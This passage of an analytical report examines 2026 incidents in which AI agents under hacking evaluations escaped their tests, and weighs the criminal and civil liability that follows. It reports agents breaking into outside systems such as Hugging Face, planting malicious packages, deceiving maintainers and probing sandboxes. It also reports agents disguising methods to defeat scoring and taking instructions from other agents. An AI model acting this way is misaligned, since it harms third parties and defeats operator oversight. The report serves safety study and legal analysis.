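The agent later stopped its attack when it saw a real company's name. When the researchers resampled from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped when the record contained a fictional company's name, and it always stopped when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real.

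An agent with a low rate of stopping over ten actions would not necessarily have continued for long. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, about half of such runs would stop within 120 actions. If all its decisions depended on the same mistaken belief, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

In another experiment, the instructions let the model end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, and it did so every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Without that option, and with unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it left the real targets alone but always began searching for other simulated targets. An agent that keeps searching like this may eventually mistake another real system for part of the exercise.

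The table compares the agents on the three questions. Anthropic has studied the January incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth than the others.

| Agent | Did it take the target to be real? | Did it take the target to be in scope? | Did evidence change its actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It usually said no | Yes, as part of a simulated internet | Only when the evidence was unambiguous |
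| Opus 4.7 | Yes | Usually yes | Evidence about permission did; evidence of reality did not |
| Research model | No, until it recognised a company's name | Yes, until the same point | Yes, but rarely in replays |
| Early Opus 4.6 | It usually said the machines were built for the exercise | Yes | Not tested |

### Anthropic's change of view

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures. It now attributes them partly to two faults in its models, which it calls biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in ways that justify what the model is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The open connection remains part of the explanation, but the experiments show that the prompt's false claim that the models were offline does not fully account for what they did. Opus 4.7 recognised that the claim was false, and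 Mythos 5 carried on while saying that it might be.

The company also looked for a cause in training but found no single one. Many training tasks use simulated websites, so a model may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its environment was not real. It was right in those episodes, but the same excuse became dangerous in real environments.

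Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably made matters worse. It had trained one version partly on impossible tasks, rewarding it for accepting failure and stopping. It released the version without this training because employees found it much more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that this choice was a mistake. In a later experiment, more training of this kind reduced the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10.

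All this evidence comes from Anthropic, which developed the models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 record so that others can examine it, and its agreement with METR provides for an initial eight weeks of independent investigation, which the two can extend. A review that covers the January incident in the same depth would be particularly useful, because that agent tried to quit eight times and its conduct may have a different explanation.

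### Simulated repeats with newer models

To see whether newer models would behave the same way, Anthropic built a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated internet. The model could solve it only by going outside the stated scope. The researchers counted runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

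The newer models are clearly better on this test, but the rates are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. An AI auditor ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad conduct, which probably raised the figures. The company does not know how often ordinary work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. The results are also harder to interpret because whenever a model caused severe harm, it had correctly said that at least some of its surroundings were fake. In 24% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people it met as bots or actors.

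Results also varied with the scenario. In coding tasks that a model could not finish without testing the limits of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross them in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, had the highest rate, at 70%. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of the production models attacked. Anthropic had deliberately trained one version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, and that version attacked in 38% of runs.

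A newer model is not always more restrained. Anthropic also restarted the original records with other models, just before the harmful actions. In runs restarted just before the research model turned to its target's neighbours, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 75%, but Opus 5 almost never did. These runs are weaker evidence of a model's own tendencies than the simulated exercises, in which each model starts from scratch, because each run covered a single turn and began from another model's actions.

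### Impossible tasks and persistence

OpenAI's agents were under similar pressure, because some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

This is strong evidence that agents went to the board because their tasks were difficult, but it does not establish how many of the tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the assigned flaw, which is more than the share that no model has solved. The two figures may measure different things. OpenAI's version of the test did not check which flaw an agent had used, so some tasks could have counted as solved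 after an agent captured the flag by another route.

The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board. OpenAI had given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy. Its agents rarely gave up on a task, which is useful when a hard task does have a solution.

Training had rewarded some of the wrong methods. One agent had to publish a post with a specific last-updated time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time there, and the scoring system rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the research model. An agent with that history may treat a deliberate limit as an obstacle to get around.

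### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Both reports on the Hugging Face attack treat it as cheating. OpenAI thinks the agents wanted solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

Wijk and colleagues argue that, soon after the message board appeared, agents had worked out a way to produce the flags without breaking into their targets. The agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a second check on how they had obtained the flags. They hoped that records of other runs, or the scoring program itself, would help them make an improper capture look legitimate. Much of the attack was aimed at defeating this check, but the researchers understand that OpenAI did not run one, so the agents could have passed simply by submitting the flags.

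The researchers also had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 attackers gave for joining in the busiest hour. They found that 97 attackers showed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. An attacker could have several reasons, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The counts are too close to settle the dispute, and the same stolen file could serve both purposes. Wijk and colleagues' account is still more convincing for the agents that directed the work, because many were already sure that their tasks had no proper solution to steal.

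Neither explanation covers every case. The classification also found 66 attackers interested in shared infrastructure or passwords, 25 following an assignment from another agent, and 21 hoping to help their peers. On the message board, some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. Several had already concluded that they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. Still, a model that treats requests from other agents as instructions can work towards goals that its operator never set.

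### Would clear instructions have been enough?

In July, before it ran these experiments, Anthropic suggested that a clear scope would probably have kept Claude offline. The results support the suggestion best for Opus 4.7, which left the real company alone whenever a note from the operator forbade access. But that note appeared just as the agent was about to act, whereas a rule in the opening prompt would have appeared about 1,800 actions earlier.

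A rule can lose its effect within a few turns. In another test on Mythos 5, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in the record, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely, and suspects that a model's recent activity makes it more likely to continue what it was doing.

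This test may underestimate how well a rule given at the start would work, because the reminder came when the model was already close to doing harm. An earlier rule might have kept it from choosing the plan.

OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the software and standing instructions that its customers' coding agents use. The instructions tell the model to stay within bounds. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. But the company changed the software and the instructions together, so the instructions may account for only part of the reduction.

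The Hugging Face attack is the clearest evidence against relying on instructions. The prompt told the agents to use only the assigned flaw and said any other approach would fail. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents discussed this rule at length and made enormous efforts to get around it. They seem to have treated it as a condition for passing the test, so the threat of failure encouraged them to disguise their methods. An agent would have less reason to disguise its methods if the rule also forbade harm to outsiders and let it report an impossible task without penalty.

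## When access to a computer is a crime

An intrusion is a crime only if a person had the state of mind that the offence requires, and the law does not treat an AI agent as a person. A criminal court would therefore care less about whether Mythos 5 believed that PyPI was real than about what the people running the test knew and intended. In most of the 2026 cases, the testers appear to have intended a closed exercise.

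There is little precedent on criminal liability for hacking by an autonomous agent. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), advice to companies from the US law firm Alston & Bird, reports no such case up to July. California's November suit against OpenAI, covered in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, is civil.

### What US prosecutors have to prove

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code. Subsection (a)(2) makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access, and thereby obtain information from a protected computer. The term "protected computer" covers computers used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, including some outside the United States, so it applies to practically any machine on the internet. Prosecutors do not have to prove that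 the offender caused damage or sought gain. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if, for example, the offender acted for commercial advantage or obtained information worth more than $5,000.

Subsection (a)(5) deals with damage and contains three offences:

- Under (A), a person knowingly transmits a program, code or command and intentionally causes damage without authorisation.
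- Under (B), a person intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage.
- Under (C), a person intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and causes damage and loss, even if neither intentionally nor recklessly.

Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Claude Opus 4.7 caused damage when it deleted a user's account. Copying a private file leaves the original intact, so it fits the definition less easily, though it satisfies (a)(2). Loss is separate and includes the victim's costs of investigating and repairing its systems.

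The Supreme Court interpreted the phrase "exceeds authorized access" narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had searched a police database for a number plate for money. He was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from files or other parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

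As a result, a tester can break the rules of a test without committing this offence. XBOW's agent scanned a site whose programme banned automatic scanners, but if it accessed only pages that any researcher could open, *Van Buren* would make a prosecution difficult.

The meaning of "without authorization" is less settled. Spill's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a copy of a post by the law professor Orin Kerr, interprets two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as making a login the dividing line. Under this interpretation, an owner's limits on access count only if the system has a password or similar gate. OpenAI's agents would have been free to read a public bug-tracking page, but would have acted without authorization when they used stolen passwords at Hugging Face. The application hosted on Modal is a harder case because it had no login.

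### The UK offences

Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, it is an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the intended access is unauthorised and the person knows that it is. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so the offence covers a hacker who is willing to enter any machine they find.

Section 17(5) of the Act defines unauthorised access in nearly the same way as professional testers do. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and does not have consent from anyone who is. The kind of access matters for agents because an owner who lets an agent read a record has not necessarily allowed it to change the record.

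Section 3 covers acts that impair a computer, such as knocking it offline or deleting its data. The person must know the act is unauthorised and must either intend the impairment or be reckless about it. Section 3ZA creates a more serious offence for unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage, for instance to human welfare or national security.

### Similar rules elsewhere

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, requires its members to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". Members may limit the offence to people who get past a security measure or have a dishonest purpose. The European Union's Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish intentional access without right when the person infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its preamble rules out criminal liability under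 the directive for people who do not know their access is unauthorised and for people a company has assigned to test its security.

Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person commits an offence if they intentionally cause access to restricted data and know that the access is unauthorised. Restricted data means data behind an access control, such as a password. For the separate offence of impairing data, the person must know that the change is unauthorised but need only be reckless about the impairment.

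All these laws were written for human intruders, who normally know whether they are breaking in. They generally do not punish a person who was merely careless about whether a break-in would happen, though they can punish an intruder who was careless about the harm.

### Who accesses a system when an agent does?

The Ninth Circuit considered part of this problem in August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, offers an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the agent sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions but never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers, so it lifted an order barring the agent from the site.

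The court reasoned that the agent "is a tool, not a person", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. Its definition of a person ends with "legal or other entity", which a lawyer might argue covers an agent, but everything else listed is an individual or an organisation. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents.

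This ruling would probably not help a developer whose agent broke into a company during a test. The developer both makes and uses the agent, and the agent's requests usually go to the victim's servers from machines run by the developer or its partner. Cooley points out that direct contact with a site's servers, or greater control by the AI company, could lead to a different result. Prosecutors could even cite the ruling, since someone is normally using a tool that enters a computer. The defence would answer that Perplexity's users had asked for particular actions on Amazon's site, whereas nobody at OpenAI had asked for anything at Hugging Face.

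The case was a civil one about a single product, and the court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win. It did not decide whose intent counts when an agent acts on its own. One of the judges asked at the June hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia.

### Intent formed by staff

Liability is easiest to prove when a member of staff wanted the agent to enter the system. Someone who tells an agent to break into a competitor's system is guilty in the same way as someone who does it with an ordinary hacking program. Alston & Bird regard this as the easy case, but it does not match any published account of the 2026 tests.

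Some writers would judge intent by the agent's own purpose. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* goes through the elements of the CFAA and finds that the models were certainly trying to enter Hugging Face's systems. It cites *The Phantom Agent*, a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, which argues that the law should treat intent as a matter of function rather than inner experience. But the article expresses doubt that anyone at OpenAI was criminally responsible, since the company meant to contain the models.

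Laurie Voss, a software developer, reaches the same obstacle by a different argument. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that the statute needs a defendant who intended the access, and that using the model's purpose would in effect make the model a person. Gervais and Nay's answer is that courts have long inferred or assigned intent to decide who should answer for an act, and could hold the humans behind an agent responsible without making the agent a person. Voss likes the proposal but says that the laws to carry it out do not exist.

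Voss is right about the present offences. A court can infer a person's intent from their behaviour, but that is different from attributing a purpose found in a machine's output to an engineer who wanted the opposite. Under an old doctrine, somebody who sets a dog on a victim is guilty of the attack even though the dog cannot commit a crime, but only if they meant the dog to attack.

Few people support punishing the model itself. According to Voss's summary, Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch concluded in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* that smaller legal changes and more civil liability would bring most of the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

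A vague instruction gives prosecutors a stronger argument. Anthropic's prompts told Claude to find a flag and set no limits on where it could look. The law firm Alston & Bird suggests that if a user gives a broad goal to an agent with known hacking skills, a court may have to decide whether unauthorised access was foreseeable enough to meet the mental requirement. But foreseeability is normally a test for negligence. Just Security, a website on law and national security, explains that under most ordinary US criminal statutes a person acts "knowingly" only if aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Anthropic's staff were unaware of the most important fact, because they believed that their models were offline.

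### Recklessness about damage

Three lawyers at the US firm Ballard Spahr make the strongest published case for criminal liability. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company may be reckless under subsection (a)(5)(B) if it tells a highly capable model to exploit flaws, deliberately disables its safeguards and leaves it some connection to outside networks. The argument describes the risk well. OpenAI ran the July test with its filters off, although it had helped write the *ExploitGym* paper, which had already shown how much those filters blocked.

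As Voss points out, the offence still requires intentional access before recklessness about damage becomes relevant. This is a serious problem for Cohen and colleagues' argument, because proving that OpenAI took an unreasonable risk of a break-in would not prove that it intended one. The same problem arises under section 3 of the UK Act and Australia's offence of impairing data, because both require the person to know that the act is unauthorised.

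Above the Law also doubts that the conduct was criminally reckless. It compares the test to a crash test, in which engineers remove a car's safeguards to find out what happens. The comparison is useful up to a point, but a responsible crash test takes place behind a barrier that can stop the car, and the dispute over OpenAI is about whether its containment was good enough for a model this capable.

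Cohen and colleagues rely on two earlier cases. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program, or worm, that spread through university, government and military computers and caused far more disruption than he had expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. In a blog post, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asks how OpenAI's case differs, since the worm was also an experiment that escaped.

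Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI built its test to keep agents away from them. The court held that prosecutors had to prove Morris intended the access, but not the damage. *Morris* would therefore be a close precedent for a developer that released an agent to spread across the internet and did not expect the harm it caused.

The second case, *Bowen v. Porsche*, concerned a remote software update that allegedly damaged cars. The court decided that the owner had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA. Again, the company had chosen which machines to contact, even if it did not want the result.

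UK law may have a gap for intrusions by AI agents. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds that the intent required by section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 appears to be missing. The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm should be an offence. Such an offence would hold people responsible for their decision to run the test as they did. Parliament would have to define the required precautions, or a careful tester could face prosecution whenever an agent escaped in an unforeseen way.

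### Continuing after a warning

Testers are in a worse legal position once they have seen an agent attack outsiders. Alston & Bird write that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and repeated signs of unauthorised behaviour could change the analysis of intent. In US law, wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge, but the person must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A company might meet this test if it declined to read its network logs because it expected to find an intrusion, but not if it simply failed to check.

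Early in July, OpenAI staff found that agents had taken over the package service. They resumed the evaluations after a repair, which soon failed. California's civil complaint alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs of escape. On the published facts, the July events are better evidence of carelessness than of intent, since people who repair a barrier presumably want it to hold. That could change if internal messages showed that somebody knew the repair had failed and let the runs continue.

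If an engineer learns of an intrusion only while it is under way, the guilty act may be the failure to stop the agent. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and then knowingly did nothing. A prosecutor could apply the same reasoning to an engineer who sees an agent inside a stranger's database and lets it continue in order to see what it does. By then the engineer knows that the access is unauthorised and may be able to stop the agent with a single command.

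Repeating a test can also strengthen the case that its operator intended the result. An English jury may find that a defendant intended a result if it was virtually certain to follow from the defendant's actions and the defendant knew this. If AISI repeated all 122 runs of its July test without changing anything, and each had an independent 8% chance of an action against outsiders, the chance of at least one such action would be over 99.99%. The operators would not know which system would be affected, but section 1 does not require them to. This argument is untested, the runs were not really independent, and some of the actions AISI recorded may not have been unauthorised access in law. Still, operators who repeated the test would be much less convincing if they said they had not meant it to happen.

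IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told its lawyers it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect frequent incidents to make it easier to argue that future ones were foreseeable. That mainly helps people who sue for negligence, because a prosecutor would need to show what particular people knew about a particular test.

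### Attribution to a company

A US company can be criminally liable for what an employee does within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* notes that this liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. If no employee had that intent, there is normally none to attribute to the company. Some US courts have added together what several employees knew, but it is harder to justify combining the states of mind of several innocent employees into a criminal intent.

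Treating an AI agent like an employee would avoid the problem, because OpenAI might well have been responsible if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test. But according to Voss, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that employers' responsibility for their employees does not extend to models, which are neither people nor employees. Weil adds that applying the rule to models would not settle every case. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles a guest too roughly at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were somewhere between the two, because they pursued the goal OpenAI had given them by means it had forbidden.

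Under European rules in both the Budapest Convention and Directive 2013/40, a company can also be liable when poor supervision allows someone to commit an offence for the company's benefit. This could apply to a badly monitored test, but only if a person under the company's authority committed the offence.

Australia's Criminal Code goes furthest towards judging the organisation itself. A court may find that a company had the required intent or knowledge if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. A developer that habitually restarted unsafe tests could be vulnerable to this argument. But an employee, agent or officer must still have carried out the physical part of the offence. In ordinary legal usage, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, so a court would have to decide whether the term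 could include software.

### Three situations and three actors

The table applies these elements to the published facts to show what prosecutors would have to prove. It does not establish that anyone committed an offence. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face evaluation itself, so the evaluation partner's entry for a breakout is hypothetical. In the last situation, AISI takes the partner's place because it tested models the developers had supplied.

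| Situation | Actor | Access by this actor | No authorisation | Intent or knowledge | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (OpenAI) | Developer | Disputed | Met | Missing at first; disputed after the July warning | Probably met |
| Breakout (OpenAI) | Partner | Disputed if it ran the agents | Met | Missing, unless its staff knew of the escape | Probably met |
| Breakout (OpenAI) | Individual engineer | Disputed | Met | Missing, unless the engineer knew and let the run continue | Probably met |
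| Unknown open path (Irregular's tests) | Developer | Disputed | Met | Missing | Met for the deleted account; otherwise disputed |
| Unknown open path (Irregular's tests) | Partner | Disputed | Met | Missing; disputed if it knew of the connection | Same |
| Unknown open path (Irregular's tests) | Individual engineer | Disputed | Met | Missing | Same |
| Deliberate internet access (AISI) | Developer | Probably missing | Disputed; varies by action | Missing | Not shown |
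| Deliberate internet access (AISI) | AISI as tester | Disputed | Disputed; varies by action | Disputed, but weak | Not shown |
| Deliberate internet access (AISI) | Individual engineer | Disputed | Disputed; varies by action | Missing, unless the engineer saw an attack and let it continue | Not shown |

The mental element is the main obstacle in every row. Damage matters less, since neither subsection (a)(2) of the CFAA nor section 1 of the UK Act requires it. Prosecutors could probably prove damage at Hugging Face, because agents ran their own programs on the company's servers and the company had to rebuild machines. Damage could also affect the sentence, because a first offence under (a)(5)(B) can carry up to five years in prison if it damages ten or more protected computers within a year. Mythos 5's package ran on 15 machines, though prosecutors would have to show that it impaired them.

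Irregular's position depends on why the connection was open. If someone misconfigured the network, the company knew no more than its customers did. If its staff thought internet access was acceptable, they knew the agents could reach outsiders but did not necessarily intend them to.

AISI's mental state is the easiest point to dispute, because it knew about the connection and had weighed the risk. However, it wanted the agents to use the internet for tools and had listed the systems in scope. Its response also counts in its favour. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that, after detecting the activity, AISI quickly declared an incident, ended the tests and quarantined the affected environments, then cut off all users' access to the models later that day. Authorisation varies between the agents' actions. Many took place on GitHub, where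 anyone may open an account and propose a change, but using another developer's exposed access token is much closer to unauthorised access than sending a dishonest message.

Individual engineers have the most to lose, since a company cannot go to prison. Voss recalls that one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors declined to charge Uber, although it had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. An engineer assigned to watch an agent could likewise become the obvious defendant, which would be a poor result if it discouraged companies from having anyone watch.

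Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. Cohen and colleagues believe the order may expose companies to liability that did not exist a few months earlier. This goes too far, because an executive order can change prosecutors' priorities but not the elements of a crime. Lewis Silkin, another London law firm, distinguishes attackers who use AI from incidents that an agent itself causes. The order applies much more clearly to the attackers.

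### Protection for good-faith research

Under US Justice Department policy since May 2022, prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that type of system or its users safer. Prosecutors should also not charge unauthorised access unless the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised. The policy guides the department's discretion, but it does not change the statute, bind state prosecutors or prevent a victim from suing.

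That definition does not require the researcher to work by hand, so somebody who carefully directs an agent to look for flaws, supervises it and reports the findings could qualify. The policy fits the 2026 intrusions poorly. The developer's purpose was to measure a model, and it cannot easily claim both that it was researching Hugging Face's security in good faith and that it never meant to touch Hugging Face. The requirement that the defendant knew the relevant facts would help the developer more.

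In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, then the UK's security minister, said the government was looking at creating a statutory defence for experts who find and share vulnerabilities within certain safeguards. In August 2026 the official page for section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act listed no outstanding changes, although a proposal would not appear there until Parliament had passed it. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance directs prosecutors to consider the public interest as well as the evidence, so they already have some discretion not to prosecute a well-meaning researcher. Mishcon de Reya warns that organisations cannot rely on this discretion, and that a criminal might pose as a defender.

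Belgium and Portugal have gone further. Since February 2023, Belgian law has protected people who look for flaws without the owner's permission, under certain conditions. They must have no intent to harm, do only what is necessary, promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and not publish it without the centre's agreement. Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. The exemption requires immediate reporting and proportionate methods, and forbids phishing, stealing passwords, installing malware and disrupting services.

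Neither country's conditions rule out using an agent, but the operator would have to make sure that everything the agent did complied, which is difficult when the agent chooses its own methods. An agent like the one AISI ran, which deceived a maintainer and hid malware in a proposed fix, would fall outside Portugal's exemption even if the operator meant well. The safe harbours also protect a search for flaws that somebody will report and repair, so a developer that only wanted a score for its model and never told the owner what it had found would not qualify.

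### Government institutes

Being part of a government does not by itself give a testing institute permission to enter other people's computers. The CFAA's definition of a person expressly includes governmental entities. The Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity, but only by US federal and state law enforcement agencies and US intelligence agencies. An American standards or research body is neither, and a foreign institute such as AISI is also outside the exemption.

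In the UK, section 17(5) is subject to section 10, which preserves powers granted by other legislation. Police and intelligence agencies can obtain warrants to interfere with computers for purposes such as national security. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no such powers, so it needs the owner's consent like any other tester.

A prosecution of the institute itself would still be unlikely. British statutes do not bind the Crown, which includes government departments, unless they provide for it expressly or by necessary implication. An American court would also have to consider foreign state immunity. These rules affect whether a court can try a government body, but they do not make the access authorised. AISI's employees have no general exemption from the criminal law, and an official who knowingly let an agent continue an attack could not count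 on being treated differently from an engineer at OpenAI.

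## Liability, notification and official investigations

A company may have to pay damages in negligence for an intrusion that nobody there intended if it failed to take reasonable care. A civil claimant normally has to show only that its case is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard of proof than in a criminal case.

### Negligence and foreseeability

To win a negligence claim, the victim of an intrusion must show that the tester owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm that the law compensates. Much depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, but the victim does not usually have to show that anyone could have foreseen the agent's exact route. If a careful tester would have expected agents to try to get out and attack strangers, it does little to help the tester's defence that the agents used a previously unknown flaw.

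In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Courts rarely calculate these values, but the formula shows why earlier incidents matter.

Suppose that an intrusion costs its victim $100,000 and that checking the network costs $1,000. At the rate in Anthropic's July figures, six runs in 141,006, the expected loss is about $4 a run. If every overstep in AISI's open test had caused such a loss, the expected loss would be about $8,200 a run, and the check would be worth its cost for a single run. At Anthropic's rate, the check pays for itself after about 235 runs, because one check can cover every run in the same environment. A developer that runs thousands of simulations cannot easily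 defend skipping it.

The risks a careful tester should have foreseen changed quickly in July 2026. OpenAI's staff knew early in the month that agents had taken over the package service. Other testers learned of the danger on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Four days later, AISI began its test, in which agents had internet access. The cases differ because AISI's agents were already online and did not have to escape, but the disclosure was a reason to ask whether they would keep to their targets. After Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, any developer that relied on a partner's assurance that a network was closed would struggle to argue that an open connection was unforeseeable.

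OpenAI's spokesman has answered criticism by saying that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. That may be true, but it is a weak defence to negligence, because a court can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

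Even a careless tester may not have to pay damages for negligence. Courts in California and England generally refuse damages for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from injury or physical damage to property, and the cost of investigating a break-in may count as such a loss. Victims therefore have reason to look for a statute that lets them sue.

### Civil claims under hacking laws

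The CFAA, the main US hacking law, also allows anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation to sue for compensation and an injunction, normally within two years. Most claimants must show at least $5,000 of loss in a year, which can include the cost of investigation and repair. Hugging Face, which had to rebuild machines, could probably show that much easily. But a civil claimant, like a prosecutor, has to prove intentional access. The Act bars civil claims over negligently designed software, and a developer might argue that this covers a complaint about a badly trained model.

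California's hacking law, section 502 of its Penal Code, also covers a person who knowingly and without permission causes someone else's computer to be accessed. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI under this law in San Francisco on 29 September. The suit appears to be the first over the Hugging Face attack, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he acted because Hugging Face had indicated that it would not sue and had agreed to a takeover by the chipmaker Nvidia.

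LASST argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that the section stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI from defending itself on the ground that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section does not establish knowledge, so OpenAI can still argue that it did not knowingly cause the access. Defendants can also still dispute foreseeability.

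LASST faces a further difficulty because it does not claim that any agent hacked it. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. LASST may still meet this test, because the state's highest court has accepted that an organisation can do so by diverting staff time to respond to an unlawful practice. LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI's technology from accessing other people's systems without authorisation. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

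### California's case against OpenAI

The state can sue without having lost money. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable but deliberately tested them without the protections in its public products. It adds that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

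The unfair competition claim rests partly on OpenAI's public statements. According to the complaint, the company promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes but broke its own internal policies. This is easier to prove than hacking, because the state can compare OpenAI's promises with its practice and does not have to show that anyone intended an intrusion. On the nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could reply that testing dangerous models protects the public, so the dispute may depend on whether the company could have obtained the same results more safely.

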